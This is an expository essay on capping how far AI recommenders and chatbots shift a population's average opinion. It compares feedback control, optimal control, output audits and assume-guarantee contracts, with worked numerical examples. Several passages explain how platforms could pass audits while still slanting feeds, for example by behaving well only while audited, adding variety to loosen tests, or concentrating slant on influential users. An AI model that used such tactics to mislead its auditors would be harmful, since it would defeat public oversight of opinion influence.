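Learning H requires experiments on users, because the algorithm can't learn the effect of changing recommendations if they stay constant. In the simulations, the algorithm adds random noise to the recommendations during the first fifth of each run. The neural networks also need training before launch. In each of 500 training trials, simulated users received random positions for 100 steps and then reported their opinions. The system runs on clicks alone only after this preparation.

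Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the error in H has bounded mean and variance. They also bound the recommendations' average distance over time from a point that no small change would improve. This bound never shrinks to zero because it includes estimation errors and the added noise. Neither result limits opinions in the meantime, but the population bound has to hold at every step.

In simulations with 15 users, the algorithm did only slightly worse than a version that knew the true opinions, sensitivities and clicking habits. Another version ignored the network, estimating each user's opinion from that user's clicks alone and assuming that a recommendation affects nobody else. Compared with that version, the full algorithm got about 1.3% more engagement and had a polarization cost about 9.3% lower. Chandrasekaran and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a recommender can win clicks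 user by user but polarization is a property of the whole network. The average opinion is also a property of the whole network, so the 9.3% figure is the better guide to how much might be lost here by treating users separately, though it comes from a single small simulated network.

### Recommenders based on a known model

Optimal control calculates the best policy from a known model of opinion change. Mariano and Frasca's first paper on the subject, *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), uses a continuous-time model with several topics. A person's opinion on each topic depends on their neighbours, their inner beliefs, their views on related topics and the recommendations they receive. The recommender minimizes a cost function totalled over all future time. The cost is lower when recommendations match people's opinions, a stand-in for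 engagement, and higher with polarization, strong recommendations, large differences between what neighbours receive, and distance from the opinions people would settle on without the recommender.

That last penalty comes close to the population bound, since it measures the shift from a baseline. But it sums each person's squared shift, so it also penalizes opposite shifts that leave the average unchanged. Like any penalty, it can be outweighed by a large enough reward.

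How large is too large can be worked out for one person with a baseline opinion of 0. Write x for the opinion, u for the recommendation, and w_D, w_P, w_U and w_E for the weights on distance from baseline, polarization, effort and engagement. The cost at each moment is

(w_D + w_P)x² − w_E x u + w_U u² = w_U (u − w_E x / 2w_U)² + (w_D + w_P − w_E² / 4w_U) x².

The recommender can make the first square zero by choosing u in proportion to x. Everything then depends on the bracket in front of x². If it is positive, moving away from the baseline is costly and the best policy is stable. If it is negative, an extreme opinion with a matching recommendation costs less than a moderate one. The condition for stability is therefore

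w_D + w_P > w_E² / 4w_U.

When many people have different weights, a sufficient condition uses the smallest weight on each kind of penalty and the largest weight on engagement.

In July 2026, Mariano and Frasca, in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), added a penalty for recommendations far from a person's current opinion and studied what can happen when the condition fails. They found five kinds of failure:

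- A best policy exists but leaves opinions unstable.
- The cost has a lower limit that policies can approach but never reach, so no best policy exists.
- An unstable movement of opinions costs nothing, so the best policy lets it grow.
- The policy includes a valid constant correction for people's inner beliefs, and the instability survives it.
- No such correction exists.

One example, with ten people and two topics, bears directly on the population bound because the average opinion on the first topic grows without limit, eventually by about 65% per unit of time, even though differences between people settle down. A regulator who measured only disagreement between people would miss this growth. The weights narrowly fail the condition because the penalties equal the critical value on one topic and fall 1.6% short of it on the other.

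### The price of using less information

The best policy generally needs everyone's current opinion to choose each person's recommendation. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (September 2026), Mariano and Frasca compared it with two policies that use less of this information. Their test network has three topics and 20 people in groups of 6, 6 and 8. The first and last groups have no direct ties to each other.

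The centralized policy uses all 400 person-to-person links, including each person's link to themselves. The two restricted policies may not use one end group's opinions to choose recommendations for the other end group, which removes 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 links and leaves at most 304. One restricted policy keeps down a bound on the cost that holds from every starting point, and the other keeps down a bound on the average cost over starting points.

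All three policies lead to the same final opinions, because Mariano and Frasca calculate the target separately and build it into each policy. Giving up 24% of the links therefore affects only the path to those opinions. They plot the loss of performance along the path but give no figure for it. The only figures in this group of papers for the loss from restricting information are still the 1.3% and 9.3% from the 15-user simulation, which imposes a harsher restriction.

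The design method resembles contracts in that it splits the stability check into two overlapping parts, one for each pair of neighbouring groups, and the whole network is stable if both parts pass. The target is harder to split because both end groups influence the middle group, so the best opinion for one depends on the other even though they never talk to each other.

The weights in this test satisfy the stability condition. The engagement weight is 0.6, and the condition would hold up to about 2.9 with the other weights unchanged. But the policies need everyone's opinions and a known model that never changes, which Mariano and Frasca list as limitations. These requirements remove much of the thermostat's appeal, since the operator again has to know how firmly people hold their beliefs and who listens to whom.

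### Users who limit their own drift

Users can also make some of the corrections themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume that a recommendation directly influences only people who click on it. After a click, the user's next opinion is a weighted average of the innate opinion (weight α), the neighbours' opinions (β) and the recommended position (1 − α − β). Without a click, only the innate opinion and the neighbours' opinions count, with their weights scaled up to sum to 1.

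Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare users who always click with the same probability and adaptive users, who divide that probability by a fixed factor whenever their opinion has drifted too far from their innate one. If the recommendations and the neighbours' opinions are far enough from an adaptive user's innate opinion, that user's click probability falls to zero. They give conditions under which users who care enough about keeping their opinion do better by adapting, even though they miss content they would have enjoyed.

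Suppose a user and her friend both start at 0, every recommended item is at 1, α is 0.4 and β is 0.2. The friend clicks on everything and listens to nobody else, so his opinion settles at 0.5. If the user listens only to him and clicks on everything, she also ends at 0.5. If she stops clicking, she ends at (0.2 / 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.17. She avoids two thirds of the drift, but the rest reaches her through her friend, whose clicks she doesn't control.

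Such users would make a central operator's job harder. An algorithm that infers opinions from clicks would rely on a link that no longer holds, since a user might ignore an item because she dislikes it or because she already agrees with it too much.

### Three companies without a common operator

Each of these recommenders has one operator who chooses every recommendation. The carbon-tax case has three companies, none of which sees the others' data. If each ran its own feedback loop, it would have to treat the other two as noise. The proofs of Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that noise is random and that the noise at one step is unrelated to the noise at the next, but competing algorithms respond to the same users and therefore to each other.

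A regulator could act as the common operator. It would then hold estimates of a million people's opinions and decide what they see, which many people would find more worrying than a shift of 0.03. The calculation would also be very large, since the sensitivity matrix has 225 entries for 15 users and a trillion for a million users.

Feedback also corrects a shift only after it has happened. Suppose stubbornness is 0.2 instead of 0.3 and the operator first measures the shift at step 10, when it is 0.040. Even if all pushes stop immediately, the shift is still 0.032 at step 11 and only falls below 0.03 at step 12, so the rule has failed for seven steps. An earlier measurement might not have helped, because at step 3 the shift is 0.022 where the regulator expected 0.020, and an ordinary poll could not detect that difference. The operator could aim for 0.02 to leave a margin, but the right margin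 again depends on how quickly opinions move.

The total also doesn't show who is responsible. The average shifts by 0.040 by step 10 if stubbornness is 0.2 and all three companies push by their permitted 0.003. It shifts by the same amount if stubbornness is 0.3, as expected, and two companies push by 0.003 while the third pushes by 0.0064, more than twice its limit. A perfect record of every step could be used to distinguish these cases, because the average rises faster at first in the second, but not to identify which company exceeded its limit.

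Supporters of contracts can reply that their scheme can use the same measurements. If local checks confirm that each company pushed by only 0.003, the excess must come from an error in the estimate of stubbornness. The regulator can correct the estimate to 0.2 and lower the joint limit to 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006. The companies should pause first, because the proof requires shifts to be within bounds at the start. If they went straight to 0.006 at step 10, the shift would fall towards 0.03 but never get below it. After a pause of two steps, the shift is 0.026, and the new limit then keeps it under 0.03.

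A regulator could also use estimates of the sensitivity matrix to set different limits for different people without first mapping who listens to whom. The sum of the matrix's column j, divided by n, is the eventual change in the population average per unit change in what person j is recommended. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this equals j's network weight times the strength with which recommendations act on j.

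Until the first measurement, though, the contracts are as vulnerable to a wrong estimate as before, and the shift still crosses the bound at step 5. The regulator can reduce this risk by basing the initial limits on the lowest plausible stubbornness and raising them as measurements come in. If that value is 0.2, the companies start with a combined limit of 0.006 instead of 0.009.

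## Limiting outputs without a model of opinion change

Contracts and central feedback both rely on estimates of how people respond to AI products, and a wrong estimate can break the population bound even if every company follows its instructions. A regulator could avoid such estimates by regulating only what the products show. Food inspectors similarly check the temperature of a restaurant's fridge rather than tracking whether diners get sick.

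Beliefs are private, and inferring them takes personal data. Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, think that an auditor should have no access to users or their decisions, partly because getting that access can be unethical. Outputs are easier to examine. An auditor can invent a user, submit the details to the platform, record the resulting feed and repeat the test a month later. If the company disputes the result, both sides can look at the same feed. The auditor needs only black-box access, which means choosing inputs and seeing outputs, so the company can keep its algorithm secret and the test still works after the algorithm changes.

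*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) gives further reasons from American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's posts. Bans on harmful content also tend to fail under the First Amendment, because platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe. A rule that only compares one feed with another does not require an official list of acceptable opinions.

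### Counterfactual regulation

Cen and Shah study what they call counterfactual regulations, which require the filtering algorithm to behave similarly on x and x′ for every pair of inputs (x, x′) on a given list. An input is everything the platform uses to choose a feed, including a user's history and contacts. A ban on targeting advertisements by sexual orientation has this form if each pair describes two users who differ only in sexual orientation. Another example is a rule that left- and right-leaning users must get similar medical articles about COVID-19.

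Cen and Shah define "similarly" in terms of decisions. They consider two identical people, one of whom sees the feed for x and the other the feed for x′. Both then face the same choices, such as whether to get vaccinated or where to eat. The algorithm is decision-robust for x and x′ if, whatever the choices, nobody could confidently conclude from the two people's decisions that the inputs differed.

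This can be tested using only the feeds. Since the two people are identical, the input can affect their decisions only through the feed. Reading a feed and acting on it can lose information about the input but can't add any. So if nobody can distinguish the inputs by looking at the feeds, nobody can do so by looking at the decisions, however people form their beliefs.

### The audit

Cen and Shah describe each item in a feed by a list of numbers, and treat the feed as m random draws from a distribution with r unknown parameters θ. The auditor estimates the parameters from each of the two feeds, and the algorithm fails if the estimates θ̃ and θ̃′ satisfy

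(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) χ²_r(1 − α).

Here α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, and χ²_r(1 − α) is the value that a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. I(θ̃) is the Fisher information, which measures how much one item reveals about the parameters.

Suppose each item is described only by its position on the carbon tax, from 0 to 1, and positions within a feed have a known standard deviation of 0.2. The Fisher information is then 1/0.2² = 25. With 30 items per feed and α = 0.01, the algorithm fails if the two feeds' average positions differ by 0.133 or more.

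The estimates come from the minimum-variance unbiased estimator. An estimator is a rule for estimating θ from a feed, and it is unbiased if its results, averaged over many feeds, equal the true θ. The minimum-variance unbiased estimator is the one whose results vary least. In the example, it is the feed's average position.

Cen and Shah also interpret this estimator as a kind of user, since someone who forms beliefs from a feed is in effect estimating θ. A reader who stays in favour of vaccines whatever articles they read has a biased estimator, and one who only skims headlines has a noisy one. The minimum-variance unbiased estimator describes the "most gullible user", whose beliefs depend only on the feed. Cen and Shah prove that when a user chooses between two options whose values depend linearly on θ, and some further conditions hold, the most powerful decision rule, if one exists, uses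 this estimator. They conclude that if the gullible user's beliefs under the two feeds are too close to tell apart, so are everyone else's.

That argument about telling beliefs apart does not address how far they move, which is what the population bound limits. A reader who overreacts might end up 0.2 above neutral after seeing a feed 0.1 above it. Her estimator is biased, yet she moves twice as far as the gullible user. The algorithm can still be decision-robust, because doubling a belief adds no information about the input.

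The main theorem assumes that the items in a feed are independent draws from the same distribution, which must belong to a regular exponential family (a broad class that includes the normal distributions) and meet several technical conditions. In the limit as the number of items m grows, the probability of failing an algorithm whose two distributions are identical is at most α. If the family has a single parameter, the test also becomes the best at detecting violations among all unbiased tests, which are tests that report a violation more often when there is one than when there isn't. With several parameters, it only approximates the best test. Real feeds are finite, and a platform that avoids repeating a story doesn't choose items independently.

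Since the theorem limits only the rate of false alarms, a pass is weaker evidence than a fail. If the true averages in the example differ by 0.1, the auditor detects the difference about a quarter of the time with 30 items and almost always with 300.

A platform can also make the test easier to pass by varying its content more. If the standard deviation within both feeds doubles to 0.4, the permitted difference between their averages doubles to 0.27. Cen and Shah see this as a benefit, because it rewards platforms for showing varied views and can let them comply without losing revenue. But it is a weakness for a bound on average opinion, because a more varied feed can have a larger slant and still pass.

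### Comparing each feed with a baseline

The counterfactual audit compares users with each other, so it can't detect a slant that everyone receives. If a platform shows all its users strongly pro-tax feeds from the same distribution, it will fail the audit only through a false alarm. The 2023 version by Cen and colleagues instead compares each user's feed with a baseline feed, what the same user would see without filtering. The default baseline is a random selection from sources the user has chosen, such as friends and followed pages, without advertisements or suggested posts. On Twitter, the baseline could be the chronological timeline.

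For each of n real or invented users, the auditor obtains both feeds, shuffles them to hide which is which, and applies almost the same test. The platform fails if any user's feed fails. Limiting false alarms overall requires α to be at most 1/n, so each user's test gets looser as the auditor checks more users. In the carbon-tax example, the strictest test lets a feed's average differ from the baseline by up to 0.133 with 100 users and 0.25 with a million. In simulations by Cen and colleagues, also with 30 items and α = 0.01, some altered feeds pass more than 80% of the time.

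Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object that a one-time test also lets an uncooperative platform behave well only while it is being audited. They observe feeds over a period and model each as a Markov chain, in which the next item depends on the current one. For each user, they compare the probabilities of the next item in the filtered feed with those in a reference feed and take the largest difference over all current items. They then average the results over users to get what they call the variability. Suppose that, whatever the current item, the next one favours the tax with probability 0.5 in the reference feed and 0.6 in the filtered feed. Favourable items are then 0.1 too likely and unfavourable ones 0.1 too unlikely, and these differences add up to a variability of 0.2.

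They define the same measure for counterfactual users, averaging the differences between the filtered feeds of people who are alike except for one property, such as gender. Like Cen and Shah's audit, this version does not detect a slant that all the feeds share.

Averaging over users brings the comparison with a reference feed closer to the population bound, but the average ignores the direction of each difference. The variability is 0.2 whether everyone's feed favours the tax or half the feeds favour it and half oppose it. It is also the same whether the slant lasts a month or a year. Huleihel and Refael concede that a platform could pass while promoting one candidate to the few users most likely to decide an election. They have not yet tested the procedure on real social media content.

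### Whether limits on single feeds add up

The lean of a user's feed is the difference between its average position and that of the baseline feed. Suppose every feed leans by 0.1 towards the carbon tax. This is below the 0.133 that the audit permits with 100 users. If the baseline is a chronological timeline, the platform can calculate both feeds in advance and make sure every user passes.

Suppose also that each person forms their next opinion by giving weight 0.7 to people's current opinions (including their own), 0.2 to their innate opinion and 0.1 to the feed's average position. The lean then shifts everyone's opinion by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per step. Since 70% of each shift carries over to the next step, as with λ = 0.3, the total shift in the average opinion approaches 0.01 / 0.3 ≈ 0.033. It exceeds the bound of 0.03 at step 7, although every feed has passed.

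A guarantee for each user doesn't provide the same guarantee for the population, because an effect too small to detect in one person can be easy to detect across many. If a feed makes each of a million voters one percentage point more likely to vote yes, nobody could tell from any one person's vote. But the yes side gains about 10,000 votes, while chance alone would typically change the count by about 500.

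Cen and Shah test pairs of users rather than average behavior, because a test of the average can pass when most people are treated well and a minority badly. A population bound has the same weakness, so a regulator might want their audit as well.

### What a population bound would need

A limit on direction would catch the shared lean. The auditor could take the signed difference between each feed and its baseline and average it over users. With 100 users and 30 items per feed, chance would typically produce an average lean of about 0.005, so a shared lean of 0.1 would be easy to detect. The auditor would have to skip the shuffle, which hides the sign, and somebody would have to score each item's position on the tax. A platform could still keep the average lean small and concentrate it on influential people, whose opinions count for more in the final average.

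A steady lean that passes the test one week will pass it every week, so its accumulated effect needs a separate limit. Under the averaging models, the population average can't move further than the sum of the largest push at each step so far, so keeping that sum below 0.03 would guarantee the bound without estimating stubbornness. But a platform that pushes by 0.01 per step would use up its allowance in three steps and could never push again. To stop counting old pushes, the regulator has to know how quickly their effects fade, which depends on stubbornness.

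Both limits also need a way to convert a lean into a push, which again requires a model of people, but the model can be fairly weak. It is enough to assume that each new opinion is a weighted average of other people's opinions, the person's own current and innate opinions, and the feeds. If no lean exceeds 0.03 and nobody has yet shifted by more than 0.03, the next shift is an average of numbers no larger than 0.03. So a limit of 0.03 on each feed's lean ensures the population bound, and the regulator doesn't need to know any of the weights. The three companies don't have to split the limit either, because averaging three feeds that each lean by 0.03 still gives 0.03.

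In the example, which has only one feed, a regulator who knew the weights could allow a lean of 0.09. The audit of 100 users with 30-item feeds permits a lean of more than 0.09. To lower the permitted lean to 0.03, each feed would have to contain about 590 items.

Even the weak model could be wrong. It assumes that nobody's opinion moves beyond the positions in the articles they read, but someone who sees ten mildly favourable articles might conclude that the question is settled. It also treats two articles with the same position as equally persuasive, although one may be dull and the other written for that particular reader.

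### A modest guarantee that can be checked

Supporters of output rules can reply that a modest guarantee an auditor can check may be worth more than a strong one that rests on an unverified premise. The contract limit of 0.009 came with a proof, but the proof relied on an estimate of stubbornness that the companies' own checks can't test. The rule that a feed must stay close to its baseline guarantees less, but an auditor can compare the two feeds to see whether a company complied. Cen and colleagues don't claim that such rules are sufficient, and recommend using them alongside others.

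This is a good reason to state companies' obligations in terms of outputs, but a regulator who did only that couldn't tell the public that the average will stay within 0.03. The regulator could use a model of people to choose the permitted lean, and hold companies responsible only for staying within it. If the model turned out to be wrong, the regulator would change the permitted lean, and no company would have broken a rule.

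Products without an obvious baseline are harder to limit this way. When a chatbot answers a question about the carbon tax, there is no equivalent of a chronological timeline to compare the answer with. The regulator would have to specify a reference answer, and so decide what a neutral account of the tax looks like. The baseline feed was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

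## Contracts that rely on each other, and what splitting the bound costs

Contracts between people are conditional, whereas a limit on outputs applies to each company whatever the others do. When Ann is pushed by up to 0.05, her contract guarantees that she shifts by at most 0.08 if Ben shifts by at most 0.04. Ben's contract guarantees that he shifts by at most 0.04 if Ann shifts by at most 0.08. Each guarantee relies on the other, and for some sets of contracts this reasoning is circular.

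### Two breaches that excuse each other

Suppose the chatbot picks up material from the news recommender, and the recommender promotes articles that chatbot users share. Neither company wants to be responsible for the other's behavior, so both ask the regulator for conditional limits. The chatbot may push each user by at most 0.004 per step, provided that the recommender also stays within 0.004. The recommender's contract sets the same limit, provided that the chatbot stays within 0.004.

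| Chatbot's push | Recommender's push | Chatbot's contract | Recommender's contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | 0.004 | met | met |
| 0.02 | 0.004 | broken | met |
| 0.004 | 0.02 | met | broken |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | met | met |

In the last row, the joint push is 0.04, more than four times the 0.009 that the population bound allows when stubbornness is 0.3. Both companies have still met their contracts, because each contract requires nothing once the other company exceeds 0.004. An auditor who checked the two products separately would therefore pass both.

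Kanno and colleagues work out exactly when this can happen. They divide a network into groups, give each group a contract, and draw an arrow from group D to group C whenever D is able to break an assumption that C makes about it. The contracts are a correct decomposition of the global requirement if and only if two conditions hold:

- Whatever a group guarantees lies within what its neighbors assume about it.
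- The arrows never form a cycle.

The two products satisfy the first condition, since each guarantees the 0.004 that the other assumes, but they fail the second because each depends on the other.

To see why the conditions are sufficient, suppose every group meets its contract but one of A's assumptions fails because of B. B's guarantee lies within what A assumes, so B must have broken its guarantee. B can do that and still meet its contract only if one of its own assumptions failed because of some group C. The same reasoning applies to C and each group after it. Since there are finitely many groups, the chain must eventually return to an earlier one, forming a cycle. Conversely, if there is a cycle, all its members can break their guarantees at once, as in the last row of the table.

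Social networks are full of cycles, since friends usually listen to each other. Putting all the members of a cycle into one group with a single contract removes the cycle. But if mutual friendships link the whole population, directly or through others, the only grouping without a cycle is one group of a million people, which leaves the bound unsplit.

The alternative is to drop the assumptions. Kanno and colleagues show that contracts remain correct under every possible grouping if only one member of the network makes assumptions that others can break, or if all such assumptions concern a single member. In a ring, where each member influences only the next, no weaker condition is enough. In a population, almost everyone's contract would then have to allow for anything their friends might do. Someone with stubbornness 0.3 who listens only to other people could guarantee only that their opinion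 shifts by at most 0.7, because their friends might shift by the full length of the scale, and 0.7 is too large to help establish a bound of 0.03.

### How a delay breaks the circle

The theorem is this strict because it uses only the contracts. It allows any combination of individual behaviors, even one where Ann and Ben both shift by 0.2 on a day when no product has pushed either of them. This can't happen in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where a shift can only come from a push or from somebody else's earlier shift. The induction proof for the opinion contracts relies on that restriction.

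The difference is in how we read the contracts. If we apply Ann's contract to the whole record, it requires her to always stay within 0.08 if Ben always stays within 0.04. Under this reading, both contracts are met if both people exceed their bounds at some point. If we apply Ann's contract step by step, it requires her to stay within her bound up to step t+1 if Ben has stayed within his up to step t. Suppose both exceed their bounds for the first time at step 7. Both were within bounds up to step 6, so both contracts still applied at step 7, and both are broken. Whoever exceeds a bound first always breaks their contract, because the other person had stayed within bounds until then.

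*Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) develops this distinction for systems that change continuously. A part weakly satisfies its contract if its guarantee holds for as long as its assumption has held. It strongly satisfies the contract if its guarantee also holds at the start and always outlasts the assumption, however briefly. Weak satisfaction is enough if influence never runs in a cycle. Otherwise, each cycle needs at least one part that strongly satisfies its contract.

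The same argument, taken step by step, shows why only one guarantee needs to reach a step further than its assumption. Suppose Ann's does and Ben's does not. If both are within their bounds up to step 6, Ann must be within hers at step 7. Ben's assumption about Ann then holds up to step 7, so he must be within his bound at that step too. In the opinion model everyone reacts with a delay, which is more than the theorem requires.

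Saoud and colleagues also give an example in which weak satisfaction is not enough. A quantity starts at 0 and grows at a rate equal to the square root of its input. It satisfies the contract that if the input stays at 0, so does the output. When the output is fed back as the input, the quantity may stay at 0 forever, but it may also follow the curve t²/4, which satisfies the same equation and reaches 1 at time 2. On that curve, the assumption and the guarantee have both already failed at every moment after the start, so there is no first breach. Delaying the feedback by any length of time, or sampling the output at intervals, leaves only the solution that stays at 0.

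This example depends on the square root, which is infinitely steep at 0. Saoud and colleagues prove that weak satisfaction is enough for contracts that keep quantities within fixed limits if responses never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs and some technical conditions hold. Averaging opinions meets the limit on responses, so the contracts don't depend on everybody updating at the same time. In the continuous version, if a system multiplies its own feedback by a factor γ below 1 and receives outside disturbances of at most β, its output stays within β/(1 − γ), provided it starts there. With γ = 0.7 and β = 0.009, this gives the familiar limit of 0.03.

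This argument works only for requirements whose breach would have a first moment. The population bound is one, because it must hold at every step. The argument fails for a rule that the average must eventually return to the baseline, since at any step there is still time left to comply. Kanno and colleagues add that the parts must be built to meet the stronger contracts, and that no known method does this for every requirement that can be written in temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and when.

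### Products that react to each other within one step

The delay must exist in reality, not just in the model. Suppose one step is a day, and two products compete for the same users' attention. Each pushes by 0.002 as long as the other stays within 0.004, and by 0.02 if the other goes above it. Both products satisfy the conditional contracts from the table. If each reacts to what the other did yesterday, and both start at 0.002, they stay there. If they react within seconds, the day can end with both at 0.002 or both at 0.02, and the contracts don't determine which. A news event that briefly raises one product's push could move both to 0.02.

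One remedy is to shorten the step until every reaction takes at least one step. The limits then have to shrink, because less of a shift fades in an hour than in a day. If 70% of a shift remains after a day, 98.5% remains after an hour, and the joint limit falls from 0.009 per day to about 0.00044 per hour. For products that react every second, the limit would be about 0.0000001 per second, which is too small to measure.

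Another option is to leave a margin between what one product guarantees and what the other assumes. Saoud and colleagues prove that if a part's output changes continuously and starts within bounds, a part that weakly satisfies a contract will strongly satisfy it once the guarantee is loosened by any amount, however small. The looser guarantee must still lie within what the neighbors assume. A gradual change in output uses up the margin before it breaks the assumption, which leaves time for the other part's guarantee to take effect. But AI products don't always change gradually. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the new model's answers may differ sharply from the old one's.

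The simplest solution is to make the companies' limits unconditional, as in the derivation. If a chatbot may push by at most 0.003 whatever its rivals do, its contract doesn't depend on any other contract, so no cycle can pass through the companies' contracts. Each company then has to design for the worst its rivals might do, and it can't blame a breach on material its chatbot picked up elsewhere. If two products are so closely linked that neither company can accept this, the regulator can treat them as one component with one joint limit and let the companies decide how to meet it.

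People can also react faster than the model allows. Ann may tell Ben about an article at lunch and hear his version back by evening. If such exchanges matter, a model with daily steps underestimates how far a push spreads in one step, and the regulator needs a shorter step even if no two products interact.

### Replacing the average with separate bounds

The theorem of Kanno and colleagues covers only lists of local requirements, so a regulator has to replace the bound on the average with individual bounds δ_i before applying the theorem. The individual bounds always forbid some outcomes that the bound on the average would allow.

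For two people, a plot with Ann's shift on one axis and Ben's on the other shows how much the separate bounds forbid. If each can shift by up to 0.06 in either direction, the possible shifts form a square. The population bound of 0.03 allows every point where the two shifts add up to between −0.06 and 0.06, which is three quarters of the square. Separate bounds of 0.03 allow only a smaller square in the middle, a third of the area the population bound allows. They forbid Ann moving up by 0.05 while Ben moves down by 0.05, even though this leaves the average unchanged.

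*Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2022) addresses the same problem for machines that share a constraint. It replaces the shared constraint with separate ones whose combined volume is as large as possible. Applied to the population bound, this criterion gives everyone the same shift bound, δ_i = ε, because numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The largest pushes these bounds tolerate are then b_i = λ_i ε, the limits that can be set without knowing the influence matrix.

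Fixing the separate bounds in advance can also reduce the total push allowed. In the group of three, equal shift bounds allowed 0.090 per step, while choosing the bounds together with the limits allowed 0.108. Ghasemi and colleagues see the same effect, and they impose the shared constraint directly when they solve for everything in one large program. That recovers the loss from a poor choice of bounds, but it still excludes the point where Ann and Ben move in opposite directions, because each still has a separate bound that must be safe whatever the other does within theirs.

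### Larger and smaller groups

Engineers can usually reduce the drawbacks of splitting by splitting less. Kanno and colleagues measured this in a simulation of twelve agents in a ring. Each agent has an upper tank, a lower tank and a pump that feeds both that agent's upper tank and the next agent's. Each upper tank must stay within given levels for 300 seconds, and each lower tank must stay above a minimum for a 100-second stretch. These requirements are strict for some agents and loose for others.

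Agents in the same group plan together. They treat water from outside the group as a disturbance and prepare for every flow that their assumptions allow. The margin in the table is how far inside its limits the worst group is guaranteed to stay, and a negative margin means failure.

| Grouping | Worst margin | Longest computation for one group (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve groups of one | −2.18 | 0.34 |
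| Three groups of four | −1.76 | 5.28 |
| Two groups of six | +1.24 | 27.28 |
| One group of twelve | +2.83 | 161.89 |
| Groups of four, two, three and three | +0.82 | 5.44 |

Larger groups have better margins because fewer flows come from outside, but the computing time rises steeply. In the last row, Kanno and colleagues chose the boundaries so that only agents with loose requirements receive water from another group. This grouping succeeds where the three equal groups of four fail, in about the same computing time. So where the boundaries are placed can matter as much as group size.

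Assumptions can also help an agent meet its requirement. Pump 12, which feeds agent 1, can deviate from its normal setting by up to 1.5 volts. Agent 1 fails its requirement when it plans alone and allows for the full 1.5 volts, but meets it when it assumes a deviation of at most 1 volt. This assumption is safe under every grouping because it is the only one in the network that a neighbor could break.

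Unlike with the tanks, opinion contracts for single people already give the loosest possible limits when all pushes go the same way, so merging people into groups gains nothing in that case. Larger groups can loosen the limits only by taking into account pushes in opposite directions, which a contract for one person can't do.

### Allowance that nobody uses

Splitting the limit between companies also wastes some of it. Suppose each of the three companies may push each user by 0.003 per step, and for several months only the chatbot discusses the carbon tax. The average shifts by at most 0.003 / 0.3 = 0.01, a third of what the rule allows. The chatbot can't use the rest, because the other companies are entitled to it and might start using it at any time.

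The companies could renegotiate. Ghasemi and colleagues automate this kind of negotiation for networks of machines. Each subsystem starts with a provisional contract and calculates how far its behavior could exceed its guarantee if every other subsystem used its own guarantee in full. The sum of these distances is the network's score, and the contracts fit together when it is zero. Each subsystem then works out which changes to all the contracts would reduce its own part of the score fastest. The algorithm adds up these proposed changes, adjusts the contracts a little and repeats. Because the score is a convex function of the contracts, the search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

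For people's shift bounds, the distance is the amount by which Σ_j C_ij δ_j + b_i exceeds δ_i. In the earlier group of three, the push limits are 0, 0.054 and 0.054, and the first guess for every shift bound is 0.04. Person 1 could shift by at most 0.02, which is within the bound, so that distance is zero. Persons 2 and 3 could each shift by up to 0.02 + 0.054 = 0.074, which is 0.034 more than their bounds allow, so the score is 2 × 0.034 = 0.068. The score falls fastest when the bounds for persons 2 and 3 rise and person 1's bound falls, all by the same amount. Changing each bound by 0.01 in this way lowers the score to 0.038.

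Negotiation was much faster than solving one large program when Ghasemi and colleagues tested both on random networks in which each subsystem has two variables. With 250 subsystems, the large program took 577 seconds and the negotiation took 11. With 5,000, the large program didn't finish in time, but the negotiation took 153 seconds. The subsystems also had weaker effects on each other in the larger networks. In the earlier version of the work, *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, this weakening was deliberate, because otherwise the effects might have become too large for any contracts to fit. Growing effects are less of a problem in the opinion model, because the weights Ann gives her friends sum to at most 1 however many friends she has, so a larger population doesn't make their combined influence on her any stronger.

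A more serious difference is that companies, unlike the subsystems of a power grid, have a reason to lie. The method assumes that the contracts are common knowledge and that each proposal is calculated honestly. A company negotiating for a share of the allowance could exaggerate how much it needs, and each answer it gave would reveal something about its product. Once the contracts fit, though, the subsystems need no further communication, so companies would only need to negotiate occasionally.

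### Pushes that add up and pushes that cancel

The largest possible loss from splitting the bound comes from ignoring the direction of the pushes. For example, a million users might all have stubbornness 0.3 and be listened to equally, while the products push each of them by 0.01 at every step. If all the pushes go the same way, the average shift approaches 0.01 / 0.3 = 0.033, which breaks the bound.

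Suppose instead that each user's push is constant but has a random sign, independent of everyone else's. The average of a million such pushes is typically about 0.01 / √1,000,000 = 0.00001, so the average opinion shifts by about 0.00001 / 0.3 = 0.00003, roughly a thousandth of the bound. The contracts forbid this case as well, because they limit each person's push to 0.009 whatever its sign.

| Direction of the pushes | Typical shift of the average |
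| --- | --- |
| All the same | 0.033 |
| Random, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two users | 0.003 |
| 51% up and 49% down | 0.0007 |
| Random and independent, fixed for each user | 0.00003 |
| Random and independent, drawn again at every step | 0.00001 |

The contracts would be a thousand times too strict only if the signs were independent, and the two middle cases show that even a slight correlation greatly weakens the cancellation. A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in any pair of users, yet it makes the typical shift a hundred times larger than with independent signs. Chance differences between users average out as the population grows, but anything the pushes have in common stays the same size. There is also little reason to expect independence when one model talks to all million users, and models from different companies may share some of their biases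 too.

On the other hand, nearly perfect agreement is just as much an assumption. With pushes of 0.01, the average passes 0.03 only if more than 95% of the pushes go the same way. A regulator who could rule out such agreement could safely allow more than 0.009.

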